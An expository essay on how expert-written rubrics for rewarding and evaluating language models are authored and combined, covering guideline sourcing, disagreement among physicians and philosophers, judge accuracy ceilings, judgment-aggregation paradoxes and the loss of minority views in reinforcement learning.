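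*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) takes a similar approach, using about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and other documents. Each criterion that makes a medical claim has a record of its source, including, where applicable, the issuing organisation, version, passage, region and the patients it applies to. This is an improvement. If "send to urgent care" in the fever rubric had such a record, a doctor could check whether the guideline covers babies of that age, and a Japanese developer could see that it came from Brazil.

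It's less clear how much the criteria themselves would change. *Position* (2026), a paper about medical AI and treatment outcomes, compares guidelines with the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a separate benchmark based on clinicians' conversations with models:

| What the guideline contains | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage that supports the criterion | 881 |
| Nothing on the point | 67 |
| Something that contradicts the criterion | 28 |
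| A statement that evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 |
| Not applicable, because the criterion isn't clinical | 150 |
| **Total** | **1,135** |

A language model sorted the criteria, with some manual checks. If its sorting is roughly right, guidelines support 89% of the clinical criteria, so the experts mostly wrote criteria they could have taken from a guideline. That weakens the case against experts. It also weakens a common defence of them, that guidelines don't cover most of what people ask, at least for questions from clinicians.

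Guidelines probably leave more gaps when the conversation is with a patient. A guideline on fever, for example, may not help much with how to talk to a panicking parent. In the Japanese version of HealthBench, 278 criteria, or 27%, concern awareness of context, communication or following instructions.

A guideline also doesn't supply the weights. It can specify when a feverish baby needs urgent care, but not whether that advice should be worth 9 points or 11. The strength of the evidence doesn't determine the weights either, because advice about urgent care could matter more than advice about fluids even if the evidence for fluids were stronger.

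Guidelines also reflect local values. A committee that sets the threshold for high blood pressure is also deciding how many people should take pills to prevent one stroke, and committees in different countries can set different thresholds. Hisada and colleagues had to replace the American Heart Association's blood-pressure stages with those of the Japanese Society of Hypertension. Somebody must also choose which guidelines to use. The evidence-traceable benchmark sorts its sources into three tiers of authority, which its developers acknowledge aren't a validated grading system.

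So guidelines are a good basis for the factual criteria, and a rubric author who departs from one should have to explain why. The 28 contradictions in the table could come from experts' mistakes, outdated guidelines or reasonable dissent, and nobody can tell which without a recorded reason. Someone still has to choose the weights and write the criteria about how to treat people.

### What philosophers put in a rubric

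Ethics has no guidelines of this kind. MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025) tests models on 1,000 moral dilemmas, using rubrics written by professional philosophers. Models did surprisingly badly on it. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) suspected that the rubrics were part of the reason, so they gave models the philosophers' task of writing rubrics and compared the results.

On 100 of the dilemmas, rubrics from three frontier models contained 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. The models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas had covered only 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models had knowledge of most of the relevant considerations but left some out when asked for an analysis. Rubrics from four small models contained 81% to 86%, which Zhu and Lazar take as a sign that small models have this knowledge too. These high scores could also mean that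 the test was easy. A long list of general moral points will touch on most of what a philosopher would raise, and the judge only had to find the same underlying idea somewhere in the list.

Zhu and Lazar then looked for points that appeared in only one of the two rubrics. They used 100 dilemmas on which the philosophers seemed to have the most to add, and rubrics from 11 models. The models' rubrics still had 2.26 times as many unique points, but of a different kind:

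| Type of point | Only in the philosophers' rubric | Only in a model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A general duty or right | 101 | 31 |
| Effects on career, finances or reputation | 152 | 85 |
| Presenting the dilemma in a balanced way | 103 | 597 |
| Steps the person could take | 132 | 594 |
| Connecting the reasoning to the conclusion | 102 | 816 |

Many of the models' extra points are about writing a balanced, well-organised answer, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers wouldn't count these as moral considerations. One of the 11 models, GPT-5.4, also helped decide which points were unique, and its own rubrics had the largest lead over the philosophers', with 741 unique points to 167. The comparison is therefore good evidence that philosophers and models emphasise different things, but poor evidence that the models' rubrics are better.

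MoReBench had told its philosophers that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include and shouldn't depend on one line of argument. In the last part of the study, GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this rule, and a second model reviewed its proposed changes. Together they rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Zhu and Lazar present the rewriting as a repair, and in many cases it probably was, since some criteria combined several demands or depended on a single word such as "honestly". But the rule isn't neutral. A philosopher who believes that only one line of argument is sound can't express that in the criteria, which keep only what most good answers share. The philosophers had the expertise, but the benchmark's designers had already decided how much of a distinctive view the criteria could include.

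### Asking the public

Some developers have consulted people with no special expertise. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model's constitution, and trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, and made some changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants.

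Both exercises dealt mainly with general behaviour, and a rubric has to be much more specific. Almost everyone would vote for "protect children's health", but that principle doesn't determine the weights in the fever rubric. Searching for common ground also favours principles that few people dispute, while a trade-off rule matters most where people disagree.

The choice of options can limit public input too. Abdoli and colleagues describe a project by Hayes Zhang and colleagues that collected 233,319 comparisons of answers from people in five countries. The participants' preferences varied much more than the models' answers did. When the answers are too similar, a reward model can't learn preferences that none of them satisfies. The same problem arises with rubrics if the public can only rate criteria that a company has drafted, because someone who wants a criterion that isn't on the list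 can't vote for it.

The Arabic project is closer to letting a community write its own rubrics, since native speakers chose both the questions and the criteria. But it covered only 70 Egyptian and 33 Iraqi questions, and the two groups of graders weren't equally lenient, so the researchers couldn't attribute the models' better scores on Egyptian questions to knowledge alone. An Iraqi Arabic speaker can say what a proverb means to them, and probably to most Iraqis, but nobody in Iraq chose them to speak for the country.

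### Expertise, representation and accountability

People defend a choice of rubric authors on the grounds that the authors know the subject, represent the people affected, or can be held to account. A project can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

Most of these projects can support a claim to expertise. A paediatrician knows how often a fever in a young baby turns out to be serious, and a survey of parents would be a bad way to find out. PRBench's qualification tests and the records that link criteria to guidelines both strengthen this claim. It is strongest for facts and predictions, and much weaker for questions such as how many families should spend an unnecessary night in a waiting room so that one emergency gets treated in time. The paediatrician will have a view on that, probably a thoughtful one, but so will the parents, who bear the consequences along with their baby.

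PRBench covers 114 countries, but this figure can mislead as a measure of representation because it counts the places the questions concern, not the places the authors come from. A question about Kenyan tax written by a New York lawyer would count towards Kenya. Every user message is also in English. Even perfect representation doesn't guarantee correct criteria, since a representative panel of parents could still believe that a baby with a fever needs an ice bath.

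Accountability means that someone has to answer for a criterion and that others can get it changed. A doctor who gives a patient dangerous advice can lose their licence. A doctor who wrote one bad criterion among HealthBench's 48,562 would probably face no similar penalty, and the published grading data identify the physicians only by anonymous codes. That's reasonable, since the physicians control neither the final rubric nor what a developer trains on it. But it means that only the developer can answer for the reward.

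Publishing rubrics helps with this up to a point. Hisada and colleagues could find the rubric that both rewarded and punished stopping a medication because OpenAI had published it, and they also released their own physicians' revisions and reasons. But they could not make anyone who had already trained a model on the original adopt the corrections.

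## How much do experts disagree when they apply a rubric?

Experts can disagree over a rubric's criteria, their weights, or whether an answer meets a criterion. Suppose three doctors review the fever rubric. The first wants to add a criterion on calming the parent. The second accepts the four criteria but would give urgent care a weight of 15 instead of 10. The third accepts both the criteria and the weights, but thinks "go if the fever hasn't dropped by morning" counts as sending the baby to urgent care, while her colleagues think it doesn't. Clearer wording might settle the disagreement about "by morning", but it wouldn't settle the other two.

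Nearly all the data concern how experts apply criteria, which is the easiest kind of disagreement to measure. Researchers give two experts the same answer and criterion and count how often their verdicts differ. Disputes over the criteria themselves and their weights tend to be settled before anyone counts them. In the project Akyürek and colleagues describe, a second expert edited each rubric, and in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, two independent reviewers ruled on disputed criteria.

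### Two rubrics for the same case

Measuring the first two kinds of disagreement requires experts to write rubrics for the same prompt without seeing each other's work. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) did this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* with Hyperscribe, a program that turns a recorded consultation into entries in the patient's record. For each of 823 consultations, two clinicians from a group of twenty each independently wrote a weighted rubric for the program's notes.

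The same model then used both rubrics to rank ten notes on each consultation. The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across seven versions of Hyperscribe, the median tau between the two clinicians' rubrics ranged from 0.38 to 0.57. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the rubrics disagree on the order of a quarter of the pairs of notes. Scoring a note twice with the same rubric usually gave the same result, so most of the disagreement must come from the rubrics. Two policies, each trained with GRPO on one of these rubrics, would therefore often get opposite signals.

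Several features of the study probably made the rubrics more alike. Each rubric had to include criteria for completeness and for not repeating the existing record, and clinicians could start from a prefilled draft. The researchers accepted a rubric only if it consistently scored its author's favourite note above their least favourite, and 3,060 of 5,797 passed. But many notes were almost equally good, so small differences could change their order. In a companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) quote one clinician who described looking for "a distinction without a difference". Tau was lowest for the last three versions, whose median scores were about 95%.

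The rankings don't show whether the clinicians chose different criteria or gave similar criteria different weights. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) also had three trained annotators write separate rubrics for some business-school questions, but mainly to check whether automatic grading matched human judgment.

Choosing different criteria can change what a grade means. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used two published sets of rubrics for the same school essays. One mentions awareness of the audience and tells raters to ignore writing conventions, while the other doesn't mention the audience and has a criterion for conventions.

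### Disagreement over weights

The best evidence on weights alone comes from thesis marking. *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues, 2026) asked 84 supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria for each part of a thesis, with 35 criteria in all. It compared their average weights with the defaults in RubiSCoT, an AI marking system. For the introduction, RubiSCoT gave "academic positioning" 16 percentage points more than the supervisors did on average. The paper does not report how much the supervisors differed from one another.

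Using the supervisors' weights barely brought RubiSCoT's scores closer to the human scores. Across 80 theses, the two differed by an average of 11.18% with the default weights and 10.85% with the best of four sets of supervisors' weights, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Two supervisors marking the same thesis differed by only 4.44%. Most of the gap between RubiSCoT and the supervisors therefore seems to come from how each applies the criteria.

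Weights may matter little here because a thesis that does well on one criterion tends to do well on the others. The fever answers don't follow this pattern, because each meets the criteria that the other fails.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights in 48 rubrics written by experts with the views of a panel of five expert characters, all played by GPT-5.5. In 10 of the rubrics, the criteria the panel considered more essential tended to have lower weights. This is a disagreement between experts and a model, so it doesn't show how much experts disagree with each other.

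### Same answer, same criterion

The most detailed evidence on how experts apply criteria comes from HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. In each case, at least two physicians judged whether a model's answer in a conversation met one of the 34 consensus criteria. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two people guessing at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians did better than chance, but they still disagreed nearly two-thirds as often as random guessers would.

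To find the source of the differences, Borgohain and Mariathas used a variance decomposition. Count each verdict as 1 or 0. The variance measures how widely the verdicts spread around their average, and the decomposition estimates how much of that spread depends on which criterion and which physician were involved:

| Source | Share of variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
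| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others in general |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

The 2.4% means that few physicians were much harsher or more lenient than the rest. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer can't fix the disagreement by removing a few bad graders.

A few bad criteria don't explain the disagreement either. The 15.8% describes how often answers pass, and a criterion that nearly every answer meets can contribute to it without causing any disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the splits, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation. Criteria with more normative language produced more splits, but normative language explained only 1.2% of the variation. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and a statistical model given the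 full text of each case couldn't predict splits better than chance.

### What is in the residual?

The 81.8% residual includes more than disagreement between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the answer being graded, so the residual also includes variance from differences between answers, even where the physicians agreed, as when one answer clearly sends the baby to urgent care and another clearly doesn't. Borgohain and Mariathas come close to treating the whole residual as disagreement when they describe it as noise in physicians' judgments.

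The rate at which two physicians disagreed on the same case, about 22%, allows a rough correction. With verdicts of 0 and 1, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the variance. Differences in general strictness account for 2.4 of those percentage points, which leaves about 58 points of disagreement in the residual. The other 23 or so points of the residual are differences between answers on which the physicians agreed.

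The remaining disagreement could have two different causes. Two physicians may hold different views on whether "by morning" counts as sending the baby to urgent care. One accepts it, perhaps because she has seen many feverish babies recover overnight, while her colleague doesn't, and they would disagree again next week. Or the first physician may have been tired and missed the word "morning", in which case she might mark the same answer differently next time.

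The data can't separate these explanations. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, and no physician graded the same case twice. More graders per case would show whether a split was a lone dissent or an even division, but only repeat gradings would show whether graders stick to their verdicts. They may often change them. In one study, pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that aren't clearly cancer) and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas, who cite the study, suggest that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, though they didn't measure it directly.

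There is also slight evidence that physicians differ in stable ways. When they allowed for physicians who are strict on one criterion and lenient on another, this accounted for about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion and left the residual unchanged. Such a physician can look average overall, so the 2.4% doesn't show that physicians have the same standards.

### When do physicians split?

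Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians' verdicts that were "met", and found that physicians split more often on borderline answers than on clearly good or clearly bad ones. The split rate was 38.5% among answers where less than half of the verdicts were "met", but 1.9% among those where more than 94% were.

Part of this pattern is automatic, because an answer that half the physicians pass and half fail is a disagreement by definition. When the researchers left the case in question out of the quality measure, the measure still explained 3.0% of the variation, down from 8.3%. This could matter for training, because a policy's sixteen answers to one prompt are often similar, and the criteria that separate them may well be the borderline ones.

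Missing information also makes splits more likely. For 8,526 cases, a separate group judgment by physicians had already recorded what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

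The odds of a split are the chance of a split divided by the chance of agreement. They are 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39, when information is missing and 0.15 when there is no uncertainty, a ratio of 2.55. True medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, with a ratio of 1.01, although the margin of error runs from 0.82 to 1.25.

The fever case suggests why. If the parent doesn't give the baby's age, one doctor may imagine a newborn and another a two-year-old, and they will judge the advice differently. When the medicine itself is uncertain, both doctors can still agree on whether the answer conveys that uncertainty. But conversations with missing information may also have harder criteria, such as whether the answer includes the right follow-up questions, and this could explain some of the difference. The categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits, so most of the disagreement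 would remain even if the prompts had no gaps.

These figures may understate how much physicians disagree about rubrics in general, because the 34 criteria reflect a consensus, unlike those that individual physicians wrote for particular conversations. Two physicians might also agree that an answer meets a colleague's criterion but disagree about whether that criterion belongs in the rubric.

### How well could a perfect judge do?

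HealthBench's developers checked their judge, GPT-4.1, against the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between the judge and a physician. These percentages probably aren't simple shares of matching verdicts, because verdicts split 19% to 30% of the time across the seven themes, which means 70% to 81% matched.

The developers also report a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians, depending on the theme. The F1 score for "met" is high only if the judge finds most of the answers that physicians marked "met" and is usually right when it marks one "met". Macro F1 averages this with the same score for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one.

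When physicians disagree with each other, no judge can agree with all of them, which puts a ceiling on its measured accuracy. Suppose that two physicians grade every case, split on 22.5% of cases and give "met" as 77% of their verdicts. A rough calculation gives the following scores against individual physicians:

| Grader | Matching verdicts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marks everything as met | 77% | 0.44 |
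| Another physician | 78% | 0.68 |
| A judge that never contradicts two physicians who agree | 89% | 0.80–0.86 |

The first two rows show why the share of matching verdicts is a poor measure of agreement. A grader that never reads the answer matches physicians almost as often as another physician does. *Exposía* (2026) reports a similar problem with students' research proposals, which two instructors graded on 36 criteria. Their weighted agreement averaged 0.787, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.198, partly because on some criteria over 90% of the scores were the same. Agreement was lowest on criteria about content, such as motivation and methodology.

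On a split case, any verdict matches one physician and contradicts the other, so a judge can fall below 89% only by contradicting two physicians who agreed. If these rough numbers are close, GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 is well below the ceiling that disagreement imposes, and the model must have made some mistakes on cases where the physicians agreed. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest instead that the score mostly reflects that ceiling. HealthBench may average its scores differently, so reporting accuracy separately for unanimous and split cases would be a better test.

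### Why matching the average expert isn't enough

A judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other could still make different mistakes. It may misgrade the same kind of answer every time, while physicians' mistakes may be scattered across cases.

Even a model that outscores individual experts may not have better judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas mention another medical benchmark on which a panel of models scored 0.47 on a measure of reliability, compared with 0.43 for clinicians. They think this was probably because the models were more consistent. A model could also score well by predicting the majority's verdict, even when the minority had noticed a danger.

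An average grade can be stable even when individual graders disagree. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. Averaging cancels out individual differences, so another 17 similar professors would have produced nearly the same average, but it doesn't cancel out biases they share. According to Nagl, law grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon, and an automated judge that learned to reproduce the average would learn these preferences too.

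On a German mock exam with a model solution but no points scheme, 15 or 16 graders marked each script, and the highest and lowest marks differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Rubrics such as binding grading sheets narrow these gaps, but some graders remain stricter than others, and graders still interpret the same criteria differently.

German examination law also sets a standard that doesn't depend on how many graders agree. An examiner may not mark a defensible, well-argued solution wrong because it departs from the model answer, and a court can check whether that happened. Nagl therefore treats agreement with human graders as evidence, but not proof, that an automated judge is valid. In medicine, the equivalent would be to ask physicians to explain a contested verdict and check their reasons against the evidence, but HealthBench's grading data record only whether each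 physician marked the criterion as met.

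## What happens to disagreement when experts' judgments are combined into one reward?

Three doctors can score the same fever answer differently, but the training algorithm needs one number for it. Developers usually get that number in one of four ways, and each can leave somebody's view out:

| Treatment | What the developer does | Whose view drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Single author | Uses one expert's rubric for each prompt | Every other expert's |
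| Consensus filter | Keeps only the criteria that the experts agree on | Anyone's who wanted a contested criterion |
| Majority vote | Takes the verdict that most experts support | The minority's, on each question |
| Averaging | Takes the mean of the experts' weights, verdicts or scores | Nobody's at first, though the minority's can vanish in training |

The Arabic project used a single author for each question. When different experts write rubrics for different prompts, they all have some influence, but on each prompt the policy learns only from the expert who happened to get it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that fitting one reward model to preference data from many raters also combines their views, without an explicit rule for doing so.

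A consensus filter favours experts who want a criterion left out, even though it looks even-handed. If two doctors want a criterion on calming the parent and a third doesn't, the filter removes it. The reward then gives no credit for calming the parent, which is what the third doctor wanted.

### Averages, medians and exaggeration

Suppose the doctors agree on the fever criteria and on a total weight of 10 for fluids, the thermometer and the baby's age, but propose weights of 8, 9 and 12 for urgent care. The two fever answers would tie if urgent care had a weight of 10. The average is 9.67, so the answer that never mentions urgent care scores higher.

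If the third doctor exaggerates and reports 16 instead of 12, the average rises to 11 and the urgent-care answer wins. The median, or middle value, is 9 either way. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) shows that, in general, an expert can pull an average towards her own view by overstating it but can't do this to a median. A typing error, such as 120 for 12, would also leave the median at 9. The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how strongly the third doctor feels, even if she has good reason to feel strongly.

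Experts who write rubrics for pay may have no motive to exaggerate, and to do so they would need some idea of what their colleagues will propose. The risk is probably greater when companies, professional bodies or campaign groups that care about the result contribute to a rubric.

### When majorities add up to the wrong verdict

Majority voting can also produce inconsistent judgments, a problem legal scholars first noticed in courts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a three-member court deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. A majority can accept each condition while a different majority finds the defendant not liable.

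The same thing can happen with a rubric that passes an answer only if it meets both of two criteria:

| | Criterion 1 met? | Criterion 2 met? | Should the answer pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The answer passes if the developer takes a vote on each criterion and then applies the rule, but it fails if the developer asks each expert for an overall verdict and takes a vote on those verdicts. List and Pettit call the first procedure premise-driven and the second conclusion-driven. Explicit aggregation is premise-driven, because nobody asks the experts about the answer as a whole.

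With three criteria, the combined result can contradict everyone's judgment. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the plan. But every point has a two-to-one majority, so voting on each point separately would approve the plan.

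Longer checklists widen the gap. Suppose three experts each mark a criterion as met 80% of the time, independently of each other and of the other criteria. With two criteria, 80% of answers would pass if the experts voted on each criterion, and 70% would pass if they voted on the overall verdict. With five criteria, the figures are 58% and 25%. Real verdicts aren't independent, so the true gap is probably smaller.

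A cleverer voting rule can't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved an impossibility theorem for yes-or-no judgments, and Dietrich and List extend the idea to numerical ones. They list six properties that a good rule might have:

1. It accepts any combination of experts' judgments, as long as each expert is consistent.
2. Its own results are consistent.
3. It treats the experts equally.
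4. When the experts split into two camps, it doesn't favour one camp's position because of what the position is.
5. It settles each question using only the experts' judgments on that question.
6. Its result doesn't change if another expert adopts that result as her own view.

No rule has all six properties when three or more questions are connected, as two criteria and an overall verdict are. A rubric reward gives up the fifth, because the overall score depends on the verdicts on the criteria. Giving it up is sensible, since the criteria are supposed to be the reasons for the overall verdict. But the experts' own overall verdicts then have no effect on the score, even when they are unanimous.

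Majority voting does work when a group's members line up along a single dimension, as *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) shows. For a rubric, this would hold if the experts ranged from lenient to strict, so that whenever one marked a criterion as unmet, every stricter expert did too. The majority's verdicts would then match those of the expert in the middle. But differences in general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench verdicts, so most of the physicians' disagreement must take some other form.

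### The weighted version

A weighted sum makes the paradox less severe because an answer can earn partial credit. If the two criteria in the table have equal weights, Expert 1 would give the answer 1.0 and the others would give it 0.5. Voting on each criterion produces a score of 1.0, which is too high but no longer turns a fail into a pass.

A majority vote on each criterion can reverse a ranking that all the experts share. Suppose three experts grade two answers on six equally weighted criteria. On the first answer, each expert finds two criteria unmet, and no two experts name the same one. Two of the three experts therefore judge each criterion met, so the answer scores 1.0, although each expert would give it 0.67. On the second answer, all three experts agree that it meets five criteria and misses one, so it scores 0.83. GRPO would reinforce the first answer over the second, although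 all three experts would rank the second higher.

Developers don't normally poll three experts on every answer a policy writes, but they may tune or select a judge to match the majority's verdict on each criterion. A judge that matched those verdicts perfectly would make the same mistake.

Averaging the experts' verdicts instead of voting on them fixes this case. Two of the three experts accept each criterion, so each criterion earns two-thirds of its weight and the first answer scores 0.67. But averaging fails if the experts also disagree about the weights. Dietrich and List show why with an example in which three economists estimate productivity per worker, the number of workers, and GDP, which is the product of the two. Multiplying the average estimates of the first two gives €3,090 billion, but the average estimate of GDP is about €3,016 billion.

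The same thing happens when a weight is multiplied by a verdict. Suppose an answer tells the parent to go to urgent care only if the fever hasn't dropped by morning. One doctor gives the urgent care criterion 80% of the total weight and thinks the answer fails it, so she would score the answer 0. Another gives it 20% and thinks the answer meets it, so he would score the answer 0.2. If the developer averages their weights and verdicts separately, the criterion has half the total weight and counts as half met. The answer then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is more than either doctor would give it.

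To avoid this, a developer can score the answer with each expert's complete rubric and average only the final scores. The judge must then be able to apply each expert's reading of a criterion, and it must make several times as many judgments.

### Why a 60/40 split doesn't stay 60/40

A minority's view may not affect the trained policy's behaviour, even when the reward averages all the experts' judgments fairly. Suppose that 60% of experts favour behaviour A and 40% favour behaviour B, giving rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. A policy that maximises its reward will choose A every time, even though the minority's judgments counted towards the reward.

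Many training methods also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. They subtract β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have shifted from the original ones. The policy that maximises what is left has a known form:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *π<sub>0</sub>(y)* is the probability of answer *y* before training, *π(y)* is its probability afterwards, and *r(y)* is its reward. If A and B start out equally likely, the odds of A after training are exp((0.6 − 0.4)/β), or exp(0.2/β):

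| β | Odds of A to B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | – | 100% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |

The policy's apparent match with the experts' split at β = 0.5 is a coincidence. With the same β, a 90/10 split would give A a share of 83%. The result also depends on the starting policy. If that policy already chose A 80% of the time, a 60/40 split would raise A's share to 86%. Developers usually choose β to keep training stable, so the minority's share depends on a setting unrelated to how many experts hold its view.

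GRPO loses even more information. As in the fever example, when a group has eight answers of each kind, the size of the reward gap doesn't affect the advantages, so a 60/40 split among the experts has the same effect as a 99/1 split.

Some older evidence suggests that training narrows a model's range of opinions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in several countries, before and after the models were trained to follow instructions and human preferences. The distance between the two sets of answers, which is zero when their proportions match, rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and American respondents. It also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. The models are old and none was trained with rubrics, so this is only indirect evidence about rubric rewards.

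Reproducing the exact proportions of expert opinion would not always be an improvement either. If 40% of doctors would let a feverish baby wait until morning, a model that copied them would give that advice to 40% of parents at random. Sorensen and colleagues call a model that reproduces a population's proportions "distributionally pluralistic". They think such a model suits tasks like simulating a survey, but warn that it would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them.

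### Using other people's scores

Combining judgments also assumes that one person's verdicts on the criteria can substitute for another's. Pan and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people each compared the same two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave an overall preference. A program, with no language model involved, named a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The researchers compared its choice with one rater's overall preference, first using that rater's own criterion scores and then the average of the other three raters' scores.

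In 2,707 comparisons, the rater had a preference and the program picked a winner both from the rater's own scores and from the average of the peers' scores. The program's pick contradicted the rater's preference 16 times (0.6%) when it used the rater's own scores and 780 times (28.8%) when it used the peers' average. The program never had to weigh one criterion against another, so different weights can't explain the increase. Averaging wasn't the cause either, because a single peer's scores produced a gap of about the same size.

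The 0.6% may be misleadingly low because a rater who has already decided that an answer is better may mark it up on every criterion. Her scores would then fit her preference almost perfectly, which would exaggerate the gap. The experiment also tested evaluation and did not train a policy on the scores. Still, it suggests that people who agree on three criteria and never have to trade them off can often disagree about which answer is better. A developer who lets everyone set their own weights but uses shared verdicts would miss this disagreement.

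### Keeping the rubrics apart

Some disagreement is error, which a developer should correct before trying to preserve the rest. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates annotators who misunderstood the task from those who read an ambiguous policy differently. It fits a simple, readable model to each annotator's labels to show which rules that person seems to follow.

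For the disagreements that remain, a developer can score each answer with every expert's rubric and openly choose a rule for combining the scores. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of such rules, ranging from the plain average to counting only the lowest score. Suppose one answer gets 1.0 from the first doctor's rubric and 0.2 from the second's, while another answer gets 0.55 from both. The average favours the first answer, 0.60 to 0.55, while the lowest-score rule favours the second, 0.55 to 0.20. The lowest-score rule protects dissenters, but it also lets an expert who gives low scores to everything decide most of the results. Both rules assume that a 0.5 from one doctor means the same as a 0.5 from another.

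Rankings avoid that assumption, but the result then depends on the voting rule. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each put a different option first. They propose that a jury rank each set of answers and that the developer specify, before training begins, how to combine the rankings. Critics can then object to a specific rule, though the proposal doesn't identify the right one.

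Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate AI systems for groups that disagree, so that the minority doesn't have to accept the majority's choice. But a government may need a single system for all its citizens, and systems with different goals may conflict.

Separate rubrics also require more information from each person. Pan and colleagues tried to infer each rater's weights from up to four comparisons in which the criteria conflicted. They found consistent weights for 78 of 80 raters, and these weights implied an answer in 110 further comparisons. The rater had a preference in 106 of those, and the weights predicted it incorrectly in 16 (15%).

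Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, apply the idea to the standards behind a rubric, which they call "meta-pluralism". Their rubric assesses whether a chatbot that changes its position does so for a good reason or just gives in to the user. People can disagree about what counts as a good reason, so they suggest three ways to report the result:

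- as a range that covers every reasonable reading of the rubric
- as a separate score for each stated standpoint, such as one that accepts only peer-reviewed evidence and one that also accepts lived experience
- as a score weighted to match the views of the people who will use the system

The second seems most useful for rubric rewards, because a large difference between the scores would show a developer where the choice of author matters. But Vishwarupe and colleagues present all three only as ways to evaluate a model.

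Their own study shows how easily a rubric can hide disagreement. At first, the annotators didn't agree often enough about why a chatbot had changed its position, so the researchers tightened the rubric, partly by counting ambiguous cases as the chatbot giving in. Agreement rose from below 0.7 to 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new rule made the scores more consistent by setting in advance how unclear cases would be scored.

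### Policies that take a stated standpoint

One policy could learn from several rubrics if each prompt specified which standpoint to take. For example, the developer could use the more cautious doctor's rubric to train on prompts that ask for cautious referrals, and a clinic that wanted such referrals could then request them. Sorensen and colleagues call this steerable pluralism. It keeps minority views available, but users don't receive them at random.

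Somebody has to decide which standpoints to offer, and a broad label such as "Japanese doctors" can reduce a varied group to a stereotype. The risk grows if a model supplies the description of the group's values. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's internal consistency to generate examples of a persona's values, without human preference labels. This saves money, but the examples may reflect how the model portrays a group more than what the group's members think.

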